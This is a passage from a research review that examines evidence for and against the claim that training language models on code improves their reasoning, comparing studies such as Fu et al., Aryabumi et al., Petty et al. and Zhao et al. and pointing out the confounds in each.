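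The amounts of training data seemed to fit the idea that step-by-step reasoning came from code. OpenAI reported only about 77,000 instruction examples, which Fu and colleagues thought too few to create a new ability, though enough to bring out one the model already had. By contrast, OpenAI trained its first Codex model on 159 gigabytes of code, equal to 28% of the size of GPT-3's whole training set. Fu and colleagues also noted that Google's PaLM, which could use chains of thought, had some code in its training data, though they gave the share as 5% in one place and 8% in another.

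Fu and colleagues called their observations correlations and wrote that there was "no hard evidence" that training on code was the cause. They first wrote that text-davinci-001 could not use chains of thought at all, but after a correction from Denny Zhou, a Google researcher, they changed this to say that it could, though much less well.

### What else changed between the models

The scores that Gao and colleagues reported on GSM8K, next to the history that Fu and colleagues reconstructed, show how many things changed at once. The last two columns give the percentage of problems solved:

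| Model | How OpenAI probably made it | Chain of thought | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | mainly text, then instruction tuning | 26.5 | 8.6 |
| code-davinci-002 | text and code, then instruction tuning | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 with more instruction tuning | 46.9 | 65.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | code-davinci-002 with reinforcement learning from people's ratings | 65.3 | 69.8 |

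The last three models share the same code training, yet their chain-of-thought scores range from 46.9% to 65.6%. Later tuning alone changed the score by almost 19 points, nearly as much as the 20-point gap between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. Some of text-davinci-001's weakness may come from how OpenAI tuned it, which would make it a poor proxy for a model that lacks only code training.

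The PAL column is more informative about code, since PAL helps only models that write programs well enough. Gao and colleagues also tried two weaker code models, code-cushman-001 and code-davinci-001. Both solved fewer problems than code-davinci-002, but PAL's relative improvement over chains of thought was about the same. These results link training on code to the ability to write programs, as one would expect, but leave open whether it improves reasoning in prose.

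Code-davinci-002 probably differed from GPT-3 in more than its training on code. Fu and colleagues pointed out that its training data ran to 2021, while GPT-3's web data stopped in 2019, and that it accepted 8,192 tokens of input instead of 2,048. It might also have been much larger and tuned differently, but only OpenAI knew how much had changed.

PaLM offers a comparison with fewer unknowns because its versions of different sizes trained on the same mix of data, a few percent of which was code. In Wei and colleagues' tests, chain-of-thought prompting helped the largest version but not the one with 8 billion parameters, so that much code was clearly not enough for a small model to benefit.

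Fu and colleagues suggested a cleaner test, which nobody had run. It would compare code-cushman-001 with two Google models, T5 and Flan-T5, because all three had 11 or 12 billion parameters and had trained on similar text. The comparison would still be imperfect because T5 has a different architecture from the GPT models.

### Commonsense graphs written as Python

Two months before the blog post, Madaan, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners*, reported that code models could do better than text models on tasks that have nothing to do with software. The answer to each task was a graph, a set of items with links between them. In one task the model receives a goal and must list the steps and say which steps have to come before which others. Researchers usually had models write such a graph as a flat list of links. Madaan and colleagues had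 the model write it as a Python class, roughly like this:

```python
class Tree:
    goal = "make green tea"
    def __init__(self):
        boil_water = Node()
        find_cup = Node()
        pour_water = Node()
        boil_water.children = [pour_water]
        find_cup.children = [pour_water]
```

The last two lines record that boiling the water and finding a cup both come before pouring. The code only describes the graph, so the result does not depend on an interpreter doing any reasoning.

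Code-davinci-002 with Python prompts beat text-davinci-002 with text prompts on most measures. Given the steps of a plan and asked only to link them, code-davinci-002 had an F1 score of 56.2, against 48.9 for text-davinci-002. It scored 63.0 against 58.0 at tracking where things such as water are at each stage of a process such as photosynthesis. When the models drew graphs linking a belief to an argument for or against it, 45.2% of code-davinci-002's graphs had a valid structure, against 23.6% of text-davinci-002's. The exception was writing a whole plan from scratch, where 64% of text-davinci-002's graphs had the same shape as the reference graph, against 53% of code-davinci-002's.

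These comparisons change the model and the format together, so Madaan and colleagues also tested all four combinations on two of the tasks:

| Model and format | Linking steps (F1) | Valid argument graphs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, text | 43.1 | 33.2 |
| text-davinci-002, Python | 49.3 | 33.0 |
| code-davinci-002, text | 44.5 | 38.0 |
| code-davinci-002, Python | 56.5 | 45.2 |

The first row does not match the main comparison, which gives 48.9 and 23.6 for the same model and format, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, most of the code model's advantage appeared only when it could write code. It led by 7.2 points at linking steps and 12.2 at argument graphs when the answer was in Python, compared with 1.4 and 4.9 when the answer was in text.

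The larger difficulty is that Madaan and colleagues treated text-davinci-002 as a text model although, as in the SCAN comparison, both models being compared had been trained on the same code. They acknowledged that OpenAI's documentation did not fully describe its models.

Fu and colleagues offer another explanation for the gap. They thought instruction tuning had made text-davinci-002 worse at learning from examples in the prompt, and Madaan and colleagues' prompts relied on 3 to 30 examples. Madaan and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that a suitable format helps a model produce a graph, but it can't show what pre-training on code contributes, because that did not vary.

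### Tracking the contents of boxes

Open-weight models allow closer comparisons, because some developers have taken a finished model and continued its training on code. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, compared five pairs of original and code-trained models on entity tracking, which means following how things change over the course of a text. An earlier study by Kim and Schuster found that GPT-3.5 could do this and GPT-3 apparently could not, and suggested that training on code was the reason.

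Kim and colleagues' test describes seven boxes and their contents in English, then up to 12 changes, such as moving a map from one box to another. The model then has to state what each box contains. The smaller models often broke the required format, so the researchers restricted the output to sentences of the right form. This keeps a code model from scoring higher merely because it follows the format better.

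Boxes that nothing happens to are easy, since the model can copy the original description. These are the percentages of the other boxes that each model got right, calculated from Kim and colleagues' detailed results:

| Base model | Before code training | After code training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.8 | 11.2 | +5.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 17.9 | 40.4 | +22.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.2 | 59.4 | +10.2 |
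| DeepSeek 7B | 6.5 | 38.4 | +31.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 24.0 | 30.2 | +6.2 |

The code-trained model scored higher in every pair, by 10 points or more in three of them. This is the best of the early evidence, because the task is in plain English and the models in each pair started from the same parameters. Guessing from the objects mentioned with each box would score about 14%, and the smallest Llama 2 scored below that both before and after code training. DeepSeek gained the most, but it also received the most extra training, about 2 trillion tokens compared with 500 billion for the Llama 2 models.

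The main weakness is that a model trained further on code has also seen more data in total. Kim and colleagues had no pair in which a model was instead trained further on the same amount of ordinary text. Models trained further on mathematics showed little or no benefit, but one of the math datasets was two orders of magnitude smaller than the code data, and the models trained on the larger ones had already been trained on code. Kim and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

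Other kinds of training could also improve the score. The chat version of Llama 2 7B, which Meta had tuned to follow instructions and hold conversations, got 24.9% of the changed boxes right, more than twice as many as the version trained on code. For Llama 2 13B and DeepSeek 7B, code helped much more than chat tuning did. Llama 2 had already seen some code before the extra training, so comparing it with its code-trained versions measures the effect of much more code, not of code versus none.

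The task also had the models give the final contents directly, without a chain of thought writing out the state after each change. The result therefore concerns how well a model follows changes while reading, which is only one part of step-by-step reasoning.

### A model trained with code from the start

To see whether code helps in pre-training, researchers have to pre-train a model themselves. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, did this with PanGu, a Chinese language model. They took the existing version with 2.6 billion parameters, which had trained only on text, and trained a new model of the same size, CodePanGu, on similar text plus about 50 gigabytes of Python. They also compared it with a text-only PanGu five times as large. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

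| Test | Text, 2.6 billion | Text, 13 billion | Text and code, 2.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Chinese law exam | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Whether code answers a question | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that code in pre-training significantly improves general reasoning, but their table supports a weaker claim. CodePanGu beat the text model of its own size on every test, but by only 0.1 points on science and 1.7 on law. It led by 4.5 points on logic, but every score they report on that test is a multiple of 1/22, which suggests that the test had 22 questions and that CodePanGu answered nine correctly and the text model eight.

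The largest gain outside programming was 3.9 points, on analogies. Code training sometimes lowered scores on tests that call for less reasoning. The F1 score for finding answers in a Chinese passage fell from 15.3 to 8.7, and accuracy on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another fell by 1 to 2 points.

They also tested chains of thought, which makes this the study closest to Fu and colleagues' claim:

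| Test | Model | Without a chain | With a chain | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Text | 45.93 | 68.76 | +22.8 |
| Science | Text and code | 46.06 | 70.30 | +24.2 |
| Analogies | Text | 32.24 | 69.55 | +37.3 |
| Analogies | Text and code | 36.12 | 72.84 | +36.7 |

CodePanGu had the highest scores, and Ma and colleagues infer that it was better at using chains. But the chains helped both models by nearly the same amount, and on analogies they helped the text model slightly more. The models didn't write these chains themselves; the researchers put a finished explanation into the input, inserted each possible answer in turn, and chose the one that made the whole text most probable to the model. The experiment shows that both models could use reasoning supplied to them, but Fu and colleagues' hypothesis was about models producing their own.

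The comparison was also less controlled than the models' matching sizes suggest. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, point out that PanGu trained on about 26.5 billion tokens and CodePanGu on about 42 billion. CodePanGu thus had almost 60% more data, which usually makes a model better whatever the data contains. The two models also had different numbers of attention heads and slightly different settings for the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. Petty and colleagues add that the longer training run would magnify such differences. PanGu also had a vocabulary of 40,000 possible tokens, while CodePanGu had about 130,000.

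The gains are so small that any of these differences could explain them. Code may still have had an effect, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

Ma and colleagues also tested code at a later stage by fine-tuning the text-only PanGu on instructions with and without programming tasks. The results were mixed. With code instructions, the smaller model rose from 25.2% to 26.1% on law but fell from 30.5% to 28.7% on analogies. They concluded that code is more useful in pre-training than in instruction tuning, as Fu and colleagues had guessed, but the effects at both stages are too small to rank with confidence.

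### A benchmark that found no benefit

Not every early study favored code. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave 35 language models seven experiments from cognitive psychology, most of them games about learning and choosing under uncertainty. In one, a player repeatedly chooses between two actions that lead to different places, each with its own chance of finding treasure. The player can repeat whatever led to treasure last time, or can plan by working out which action leads where. Planning this way is called model-based, and it is the closest thing in the benchmark to multi-step reasoning.

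Coda-Forno and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of each feature of a model while holding the others fixed. Larger models did better overall and played in a more model-based way. Training on code had no substantial effect on either.

The null result is weak evidence about pre-training, however, because the study marked several models as having no code training when they had some. These included text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which both came from code-davinci-002, and Llama 2, which had some code in its pre-training. The regression therefore compared a few models that specialized in code with general models, many of which had also been trained on code.

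The benchmark also did not test whether code training makes chains of thought more useful. Coda-Forno and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompts on five models, all of which they had marked as having no code training.

### Why researchers expected code to help

Researchers supported the hypothesis with plausible reasons as well as scores. Fu and colleagues likened writing a program as a sequence of procedures to solving a task step by step. They also likened object-oriented programming, which builds a program from units that each have their own data and functions, to splitting a hard task into easier ones. Ma and colleagues made a similar point with quicksort, a sorting method that picks one element, separates the smaller elements from the larger ones, and sorts each group in the same way. To test this idea, researchers would need to check whether models trained on more code write better-organized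 reasoning in prose. The closest evidence is that the chain-of-thought scores of OpenAI's models rose, but the rise could have several causes.

Programs also make dependencies explicit, often over long distances. Fu and colleagues credit Peter Liu of Google with observing that the next word of ordinary text usually depends on nearby words, whereas a program may refer to a definition hundreds of lines earlier or close a bracket that opened long before. Ma and colleagues traced how the result of a short averaging program depends on a running total, which in turn depends on each number in the list. Reasoning over many steps needs similar links. Fu and colleagues left this idea for future work, and none of these studies isolates the effect of such dependencies.

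Kim and Schuster gave a narrower reason. To predict the next line of a correct program, a model has to keep track of the values of variables, which may teach it to follow changes more effectively than prose does. The box test examines this skill directly. Theirs is the only proposed reason that these studies tested reasonably closely, and the result was favorable, with the reservation about the amount of training.

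Petty and colleagues emphasize the reuse of names. The same functions and variables recur throughout a program in new combinations, so a model trained on code gets constant practice at recombining familiar parts. SCAN tests this kind of ability, but the scores of OpenAI's models on it can't isolate the effect of code. To test the idea, Petty and colleagues trained their own models on data with different proportions of code.

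Code is also less ambiguous than prose. In the pens problem, the shop "packs the rest", and a reader has to work out what "the rest" refers to. In the program, that quantity is named `left` and defined in the line above. Ma and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect better reasoning from code, and Petty and colleagues add that programmers use tools that catch mistakes, so published code tends to be of high quality. Real code also contains a lot of prose, in comments that explain what the next lines do. Petty and colleagues speculate that pairing a program with its description may matter for tasks that involve no code, but they did not test this by removing the comments from their training data.

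## What happens to reasoning when the amount of code in pre-training is varied?

Early comparisons, including the one by Ma and colleagues, could not isolate the effect of code because the models also differed in other ways. Later researchers pre-trained otherwise identical models and varied only the mixture of code and text. Their results conflict. In some experiments a moderate share of code raised scores on language tasks, and in others models did better at hard mathematics without code.

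### Replacing text and adding to it

Changing the code share of a training set always changes something else as well. In the replacement design, which Petty and colleagues call competitive, the total number of tokens stays fixed, so each token of code takes the place of a token of text. With a code share of $m$,

$$N_{\text{code}}=m\,N_{\text{total}},\qquad N_{\text{text}}=(1-m)\,N_{\text{total}}$$

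In the addition design, which they call additive, the amount of text stays fixed and the code comes on top, so the total grows:

$$N_{\text{total}}=\frac{N_{\text{text}}}{1-m}$$

Petty and colleagues started from 132 billion tokens of text. The formulas then give these mixtures, in billions of tokens:

| Code share | Replacement | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 132 text | 132 text |
| 25% | 99 text, 33 code | 132 text, 44 code |
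| 50% | 66 text, 66 code | 132 text, 132 code |

Replacing text with code reflects the choice a developer faces with a fixed computing budget, but a lower score may then come from having less text rather than from the code itself. Adding code keeps the amount of text the same but increases the total amount of training data, so Petty and colleagues also trained text-only models on the same larger totals.

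When a model trained on 132 billion tokens each of text and code is compared with one trained on 264 billion tokens of text, code still replaces text, but the total number of tokens is larger. A controlled experiment therefore measures how useful code is relative to the text it replaces, so the result depends on how useful that text was.

### Code shares from zero to 100%

*To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) used the replacement design. The researchers, at the AI company Cohere, pre-trained 64 models with either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. Their text was a cleaned mixture of web pages, books, scientific papers and Wikipedia. They removed GitHub, where programmers publish code, and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, from this mixture. Most of their code came from GitHub.

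Aryabumi and colleagues trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. On the tests they group as natural language reasoning, the model with 25% code did best, scoring 3.4% higher than the text-only model in relative terms. Scores were around 50%, so the gain was less than 2 percentage points. Performance held up to 75% code, then dropped quickly, and the all-code model scored 18.3% below the text-only one in relative terms. With only one model per share, it is hard to tell a gain of 2 points from ordinary variation between training runs.

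World knowledge, measured with two sets of factual questions, fell with each increase in the proportion of code. The relative loss was 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%.

Few questions in the reasoning tests require several steps. Five of the 11 benchmarks test question answering about passages, school science or social situations. Others test whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, how a story continues, or what a pronoun refers to. The models got no worked examples and were scored on accuracy. Sprague and colleagues found that writing out a chain of thought makes almost no difference on questions like these, so a higher score is weak evidence of better step-by-step reasoning.

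### Starting with code

Aryabumi and colleagues got their larger gains by changing the order of the data. They trained one model on 200 billion tokens of code, then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. Before the final stage of training, it scored 53.3% on the reasoning tests, against 49.0% for a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text, a relative gain of 8.8%.

Pre-training often ends with a "cooldown", a short stage with better data and a shrinking learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Here the cooldown had 40 billion tokens, a fifth of them code. These are the reasoning scores before and after it, in percent, with the tokens each model had read beforehand:

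| Model | Text (billions) | Code (billions) | Before cooldown | After cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 400 | 0 | 49.0 | 54.1 |
| Half code throughout | 200 | 200 | 51.8 | 53.2 |
| Half code, then mostly text | 280 | 120 | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| Code, then mostly text | 180 | 220 | 53.3 | 52.1 |

After the cooldown, the model that started with code was 2 points behind the one trained on no code before it. Only the model that started with an even mixture kept a lead, which had shrunk to 0.8 points. The 8.8% gain therefore applies to models that have not finished training.

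Every model in the table saw 8 billion tokens of code during the cooldown, so the table does not show that code is useless. When Aryabumi and colleagues left code out of the cooldown for the model in the third row, the cooldown did not improve its scores on the reasoning tests. A small amount of code late in training may improve these scores as much as a large amount early on, although the evidence again comes from single models.

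The same pattern appeared at 2.8 billion parameters, but the gains reported at that size are relative to the model trained on half code throughout. They therefore measure the benefit of moving to mostly text after some early training on code, not of including code at all.

The same study also varied the kind of code given to models trained only on code. Replacing 15% of the code with related material, such as GitHub issues, Stack Exchange threads and notebooks that mix programs with explanations, raised reasoning scores by a relative 6.3%. Replacing 20% with markup, such as web pages and formatted documents, raised them by 2.8%. The largest gain, 9%, came from replacing 10% with synthetic Python problems whose solutions had passed formal checks. The first two changes add prose, which a model trained only on code badly lacks. The third suggests that the quality of the code also matters.

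Their only test of worked mathematics was GSM8K, reported in an appendix. A model trained on code at every stage solved 4.12% of the problems, and a model trained without code solved 2.9%. This is a relative gain of 42%, but only about 12 more problems in every 1,000, and both models failed almost all of the problems.

### Structured outputs, arithmetic and facts

Petty and colleagues used smaller models, with 374 million parameters, but ran both designs and trained each mixture from five random starting points. They took text from a cleaned crawl of the web and code from public GitHub files. The code share went up to 90% in the replacement design and 50% in the addition design.

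They were mainly interested in whether code teaches a model to recombine familiar parts. After pre-training, they fine-tuned the models to translate sentences into logical notation. "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" becomes

```text
eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))
```

In the hardest test cases, a familiar structure appears in a new place. For example, phrases like "on the bed" describe only the object of a sentence in the fine-tuning data, but describe the subject in the test.

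For each task, Petty and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy against code share. In the addition design, the lines for these hard cases predict 24.5% accuracy at 50% code and 14.6% for a text-only model with the same total number of tokens. This is the clearest benefit in their study, since it remains after controlling for the amount of data. Models trained with code got better at working out which word fills which role. Better-formed output does not explain the gain, because code made almost no difference to whether the parentheses balanced.

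Code in pre-training helped with recombination when the output looked like code but hurt when it was English. Petty and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to turn active sentences into passive ones, which likewise requires applying a known rule to new combinations. The fitted lines predict 64% accuracy for a model pre-trained on 50% code and 82% for a text-only model pre-trained on the same total amount of data.

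They tested other abilities with BIG-bench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, excluding its programming tasks and giving no worked examples. Arithmetic improved with more code, especially on longer numbers. In the replacement design, the fitted gain from 0% to 100% code was 6.2 points for one-digit numbers and 13.5 for four-digit numbers, though measured accuracy peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall. The gains were about three times as large in the addition design, but those models were also trained on more data, and the fitted lines for arithmetic have no text-only control.

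The arithmetic questions are also multiple choice. One asks for 68,824 × 42,716, and the options include "banana" and "house". Rounding to 70,000 × 43,000, or about 3 billion, is enough to pick the right answer. The gains show a better sense of numbers, but not necessarily the ability to do long multiplication.

Four tasks that depend on knowledge of language or the world got slightly worse. In the replacement design, the fitted loss was 9.3 points for finding the shared meaning of a group of words, 8.4 for general knowledge, 4.7 for reasoning about imaginary situations and 1.3 for judging what a speaker implies. The last task improved slightly in the addition design, so its result is best read as no effect.

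Petty and colleagues used a permutation test to see whether code helps overall. They shuffled the code shares within each task, so that any link between code and accuracy was accidental, then refitted the lines and compared the real slopes with the shuffled ones. On multiple-choice tasks in the replacement design, the real slopes varied more from task to task ($p = 0.0002$) and had a higher upper quartile ($p = 0.006$), but their average did not differ significantly from chance.

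More code clearly improved performance on some tasks and spread the results out, but did not detectably change the average. Petty and colleagues write in their discussion that code tends to improve performance "in aggregate", but the test supports that only for the upper end of the distribution.

### Programs without the prose around them

GitHub files contain comments, documentation and other prose, so adding code to a pre-training mixture also adds text about code. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by sorting a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens into seven domains. "Code" held standalone programs and functions, stripped of comments and explanations. "Code-NL" held mixtures of code and natural language, such as notebooks, question-and-answer pages and worked problems in finance or science. The other five were mathematics,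 web text, books, Wikipedia and multilingual text.

They then pre-trained one model on all the domains and another on all but Code, using the same number of tokens. For the second model, they replaced the Code tokens with tokens from the other six domains, including Code-NL, in proportion to each domain's size. Both were mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts.

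As expected, the model without code was much worse at programming. At mathematics it was better. The model with code scored 14.38% lower on average, in relative terms, and the difference was largest on the hard tests:

| Test | Relative change with code (%) |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.4 |
| CMath (Chinese school mathematics) | −3 |
| MathBench | −10.23 |
| College Math | −12.48 |
| MATH | −22.64 |
| OlympiadBench | −47.16 |
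| Minerva-Math | −71.53 |

Relative changes look dramatic when scores are low. Zhao and colleagues' smaller models scored between 7% and 18% on Minerva-Math, where a relative drop of 70% would be 5 to 13 points. An appendix gives absolute scores for four of these smaller models, two with experts and two of the ordinary "dense" kind. Each cell shows the percentage solved with code in pre-training and then without it:

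| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 54.6, 56.5 | 26.4, 33.6 | 10.2, 9.3 |
| 16 experts | 46.4, 49.7 | 24.0, 27.0 | 14.2, 10.8 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 64.6, 63.1 | 38.0, 45.4 | 15.6, 12.9 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 27.0, 29.6 | 22.8, 25.6 | 4.2, 0.6 |

On MATH-500, a sample of the MATH test, every model did better without code in its pre-training data, by 3 to 7 points. On OlympiadBench every model did better with code, the opposite of the result for the main model. Zhao and colleagues write that the qualitative trends hold across model sizes, but this is true of MATH and not OlympiadBench. Averaged over all the mathematical tests in the appendix, the models without code lead by 1 to 2 points, whereas the average scores that Zhao and colleagues report give a lead of 1.3 to 5.0 points.

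Their result can also be explained without assuming that code interferes with reasoning. When they removed the code, its tokens went to the other domains, including mathematics. If code had made up 20% of the mixture, for instance, the model trained without it would have seen 25% more mathematics. These scores depend heavily on mathematical text. Removing it from the 5-billion-parameter model's training data cut MATH-500 from 38.0% to 11.6%. Zhao and colleagues note that a larger budget for code leaves less for mathematics. The result would then show that a token of code helps less with competition problems than a token from the rest of the mixture.

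The pool holds 10 trillion tokens, but each model was probably trained on only a small part of it. Zhao and colleagues describe training runs of 24,000 steps with 2,048 sequences per step. If each sequence had 4,096 tokens, a common length, each run used about 200 billion tokens, the same as in Aryabumi and colleagues' experiment on code shares.

### Mathematical text that looks like code

If standalone programs don't help with mathematics, the gains in earlier studies must have another cause. Zhao and colleagues suggest that they came from visible structure in the reasoning, meaning explicit subgoals, numbered steps, separate cases and checks. They call mathematical texts with this structure "cognitive scaffolds".

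To find such texts, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish 200,000 samples of code from 200,000 samples of ordinary web text, then ran it on their mathematical data. The classifier was not trained on mathematics, so it picked out the mathematical texts that most resemble code. Their example is a solution to the problem of finding every integer $n$ for which $n^2+n+1$ divides $n^5+n^2+1$. The solution states the divisor, reduces the higher powers using the fact that $n^3$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by it, shows that $n^2+n+1$ must divide $2n+1$, and then limits the values $n$ can take. Each step has its own heading and indented lines.

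Zhao and colleagues replaced part of the mathematical data with these texts, keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. Average mathematical performance rose by 17.56% in relative terms, with gains of 23.17% on MATH and 47.78% on OlympiadBench. GSM8K scores fell by 6.29%, and programming scores fell by about 1%. The model also used nearly the same experts for each kind of input as before. This suggests that the new texts did not disturb its other abilities, but it does not explain why the scores rose.

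The selected texts differed from the rest in more than structure:

| Feature | All mathematical data | Selected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Text length | 531 | 2,821 |
| Average number of derivation steps | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Share of mathematical symbols | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| Indentation ratio | 0.0006 | 0.54 |

The selected texts were about five times as long but had only about a third more steps. Longer solutions probably explain more and skip less, and they may come from better sources. The comparison was with the ordinary mathematical data, so it can't separate the benefit of code-like structure from the benefit of long, detailed solutions. A control with equally long texts that the classifier rejected would separate the two.

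### Why the results differ

Zhao and colleagues attribute the conflict between their results and those of Aryabumi and colleagues to different definitions of code. Aryabumi and colleagues trained their code-first model on a mixture that was 20% markup, and more than half of the markup files were Markdown, a format for ordinary documents. Petty and colleagues kept the comments in their code. If the benefit comes from text that mixes prose with code, both groups would have attributed it to code.

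This is plausible, and it fits the gain that Aryabumi and colleagues saw from Stack Exchange threads and notebooks. But Zhao and colleagues kept the Code-NL domain unchanged in every model, so their experiment shows that standalone code was not the source of a gain in mathematics but doesn't measure what mixed text contributes.

The replaced text probably matters as much as the definition. Aryabumi and colleagues trained their text-only model on general text without programming sites, so code was the main source of structured material in their mixtures. Zhao and colleagues' model without code still trained on mathematics and on mixed code and prose, which left less for standalone programs to add. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) shows how much the choice of text can matter. Its researchers removed one source at a time from a small model's pre-training data, and removing FineWeb-Edu, a collection of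 educational web pages, most worsened the model's predictions of test material in general knowledge, mathematics and code. They did not measure how many problems the model solved.

The choice of benchmarks also explains part of the disagreement. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) correlates accuracy on each test with the share of code in pre-training. Among models with 1 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.94 for HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, and −0.77 for PIQA, which asks about physical tasks. It was +0.51 for questions about social situations, and scores on hard school science questions also rose with code. Some of the signs reversed at other model sizes. A correlation does not measure the size of an effect, but these results show that an average over such tests depends heavily on which ones it includes.

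The choice of tests can't fully explain the disagreement, because the studies also disagree on tests they both used. Aryabumi and colleagues included HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, among their reasoning tests. All four of Zhao and colleagues' smaller models did worse on HellaSwag with code, and none did better on ARC-Easy. On ARC-Easy, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 34.0% with code and 47.4% without. That model's size is between the two sizes that Aryabumi and colleagues trained, so model size does not explain the difference either. The remaining possible explanations are differences in what counted as code, differences in the text it replaced, and chance differences between single training runs.

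Aryabumi et al. and Petty et al. both found that world knowledge declines as code makes up a larger share of the pre-training data, and Petty et al. saw this even when the amount of text stayed the same.

### Text that shows its reasoning

Another way to improve reasoning is to include worked solutions in pre-training. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia pre-trained four models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One model was trained only on a general corpus of web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, questions with reasoned answers replaced 20% of the tokens, just as code replaces other text in a replacement design. These questions and answers came from a large, varied collection of 336 billion tokens, a small set of 1.2 million examples with long chains of thought from strong models, or both.

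These are average scores straight after pre-training, in percent:

| Reasoning text in pre-training | Mathematics | Programming | Commonsense and reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.17 | 40.89 | 75.63 |
| Small set of long chains | 52.60 | 44.32 | 76.09 |
| Large, varied collection | 75.56 | 49.94 | 76.48 |
| Both | 72.37 | 52.60 | 76.83 |

The mathematical score, which averages GSM8K and MATH-500, rose by 28 points with the large collection, a larger gain than any experiment with code produced. The score in the last column, which averages four tests including HellaSwag and pronoun questions like those in Aryabumi and colleagues' suite, barely changed. A model can therefore become much better at solving problems in steps while its score on such tests stays almost the same, which is another reason not to treat them as a measure of multi-step reasoning.

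Akter and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quality at this stage. Repetition may also explain the small set's weak result. Its 1.2 million examples would each have to be repeated many times to fill 200 billion tokens, unless they averaged over 160,000 tokens each. The large collection could fill the same space without repeats.

The advantage lasted through later training. Akter and colleagues fine-tuned the models with no reasoning text and with both sources on the same high-quality solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. These are the percentages they solved afterwards:

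| Test | No reasoning text in pre-training | Both sources |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.83 | 93.07 |
| MATH-500 | 72.05 | 87.13 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.29 | 45.21 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.04 | 33.96 |

Doubling the fine-tuning data improved the model pre-trained without reasoning text, but it still scored lower on average than every model pre-trained with such text.

This supports Zhao and colleagues' idea that worked reasoning is the useful ingredient, but it doesn't rule out that code also helps, because 17% to 21% of the reasoning data was about code and the general corpus contained code too. The experiment shows that a model trained on plenty of ordinary code can still gain a great deal from text that shows worked reasoning.

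Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, looked for the best share of such text. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, mixing mathematical web pages with solved problems. Instead of accuracy they measured loss on written GSM8K solutions, meaning how poorly the model predicts each next token. Lower is better:

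| Share of solved problems | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.785 | 1.613 | 1.608 | 1.674 | 1.768 | 2.035 | 7.513 |

A loss of 1.785 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 17% on average, and a loss of 1.608 to about 20%. The best training mixture had roughly 20% solved problems. A model trained only on solved problems failed badly, because the collection had just 277 million tokens and the model went through it about 36 times, largely memorizing it. The best share rose when Huang and colleagues made more of the collection available, so 20% is not a general rule. Introducing the solved problems early in training also worked better than saving them for the end.

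Their theory describes the trade-off behind these numbers. They consider a simplified model that learns single facts, such as which state follows from another, and also learns from chains that combine $L$ facts. A fraction $q$ of the facts never appears in any chain. For a large world of facts, the weight on single facts that best prepares the model to use those missing facts in a chain is approximately

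$$\beta=\frac{1}{2-z+\sqrt{z^2-z+1}},\qquad z=L(1-q)$$

If a quarter of the facts are missing from the chains, the best weight on single facts is about 0.55 for chains of two steps and 0.61 for chains of four, so longer chains call for more practice on single facts. The best weight always lies between one third and two thirds, so the model needs both single facts and chains. Code presents a similar trade-off when the amount of training data is fixed, since it may teach a model to combine information but leaves less room for text that supplies the information.

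### Which experiments tested written solutions

Fu and colleagues originally claimed that code teaches models to use chains of thought. Few of these experiments could have detected such an effect. Petty and colleagues scored final answers and logical notation, and never had a model write out its reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues had models write out their reasoning only on GSM8K, where the models solved 3% to 4% of the problems. Of the three studies, only Zhao and colleagues' gives substantial evidence on code and multi-step work, because it used several mathematical tests that models normally answer by writing a solution. In that study, the effect of code was neutral on easy problems and mostly negative on hard ones.

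Akter and colleagues tested written solutions thoroughly, but they varied reasoning text rather than code. Huang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts a correct solution, which is easier than producing one.

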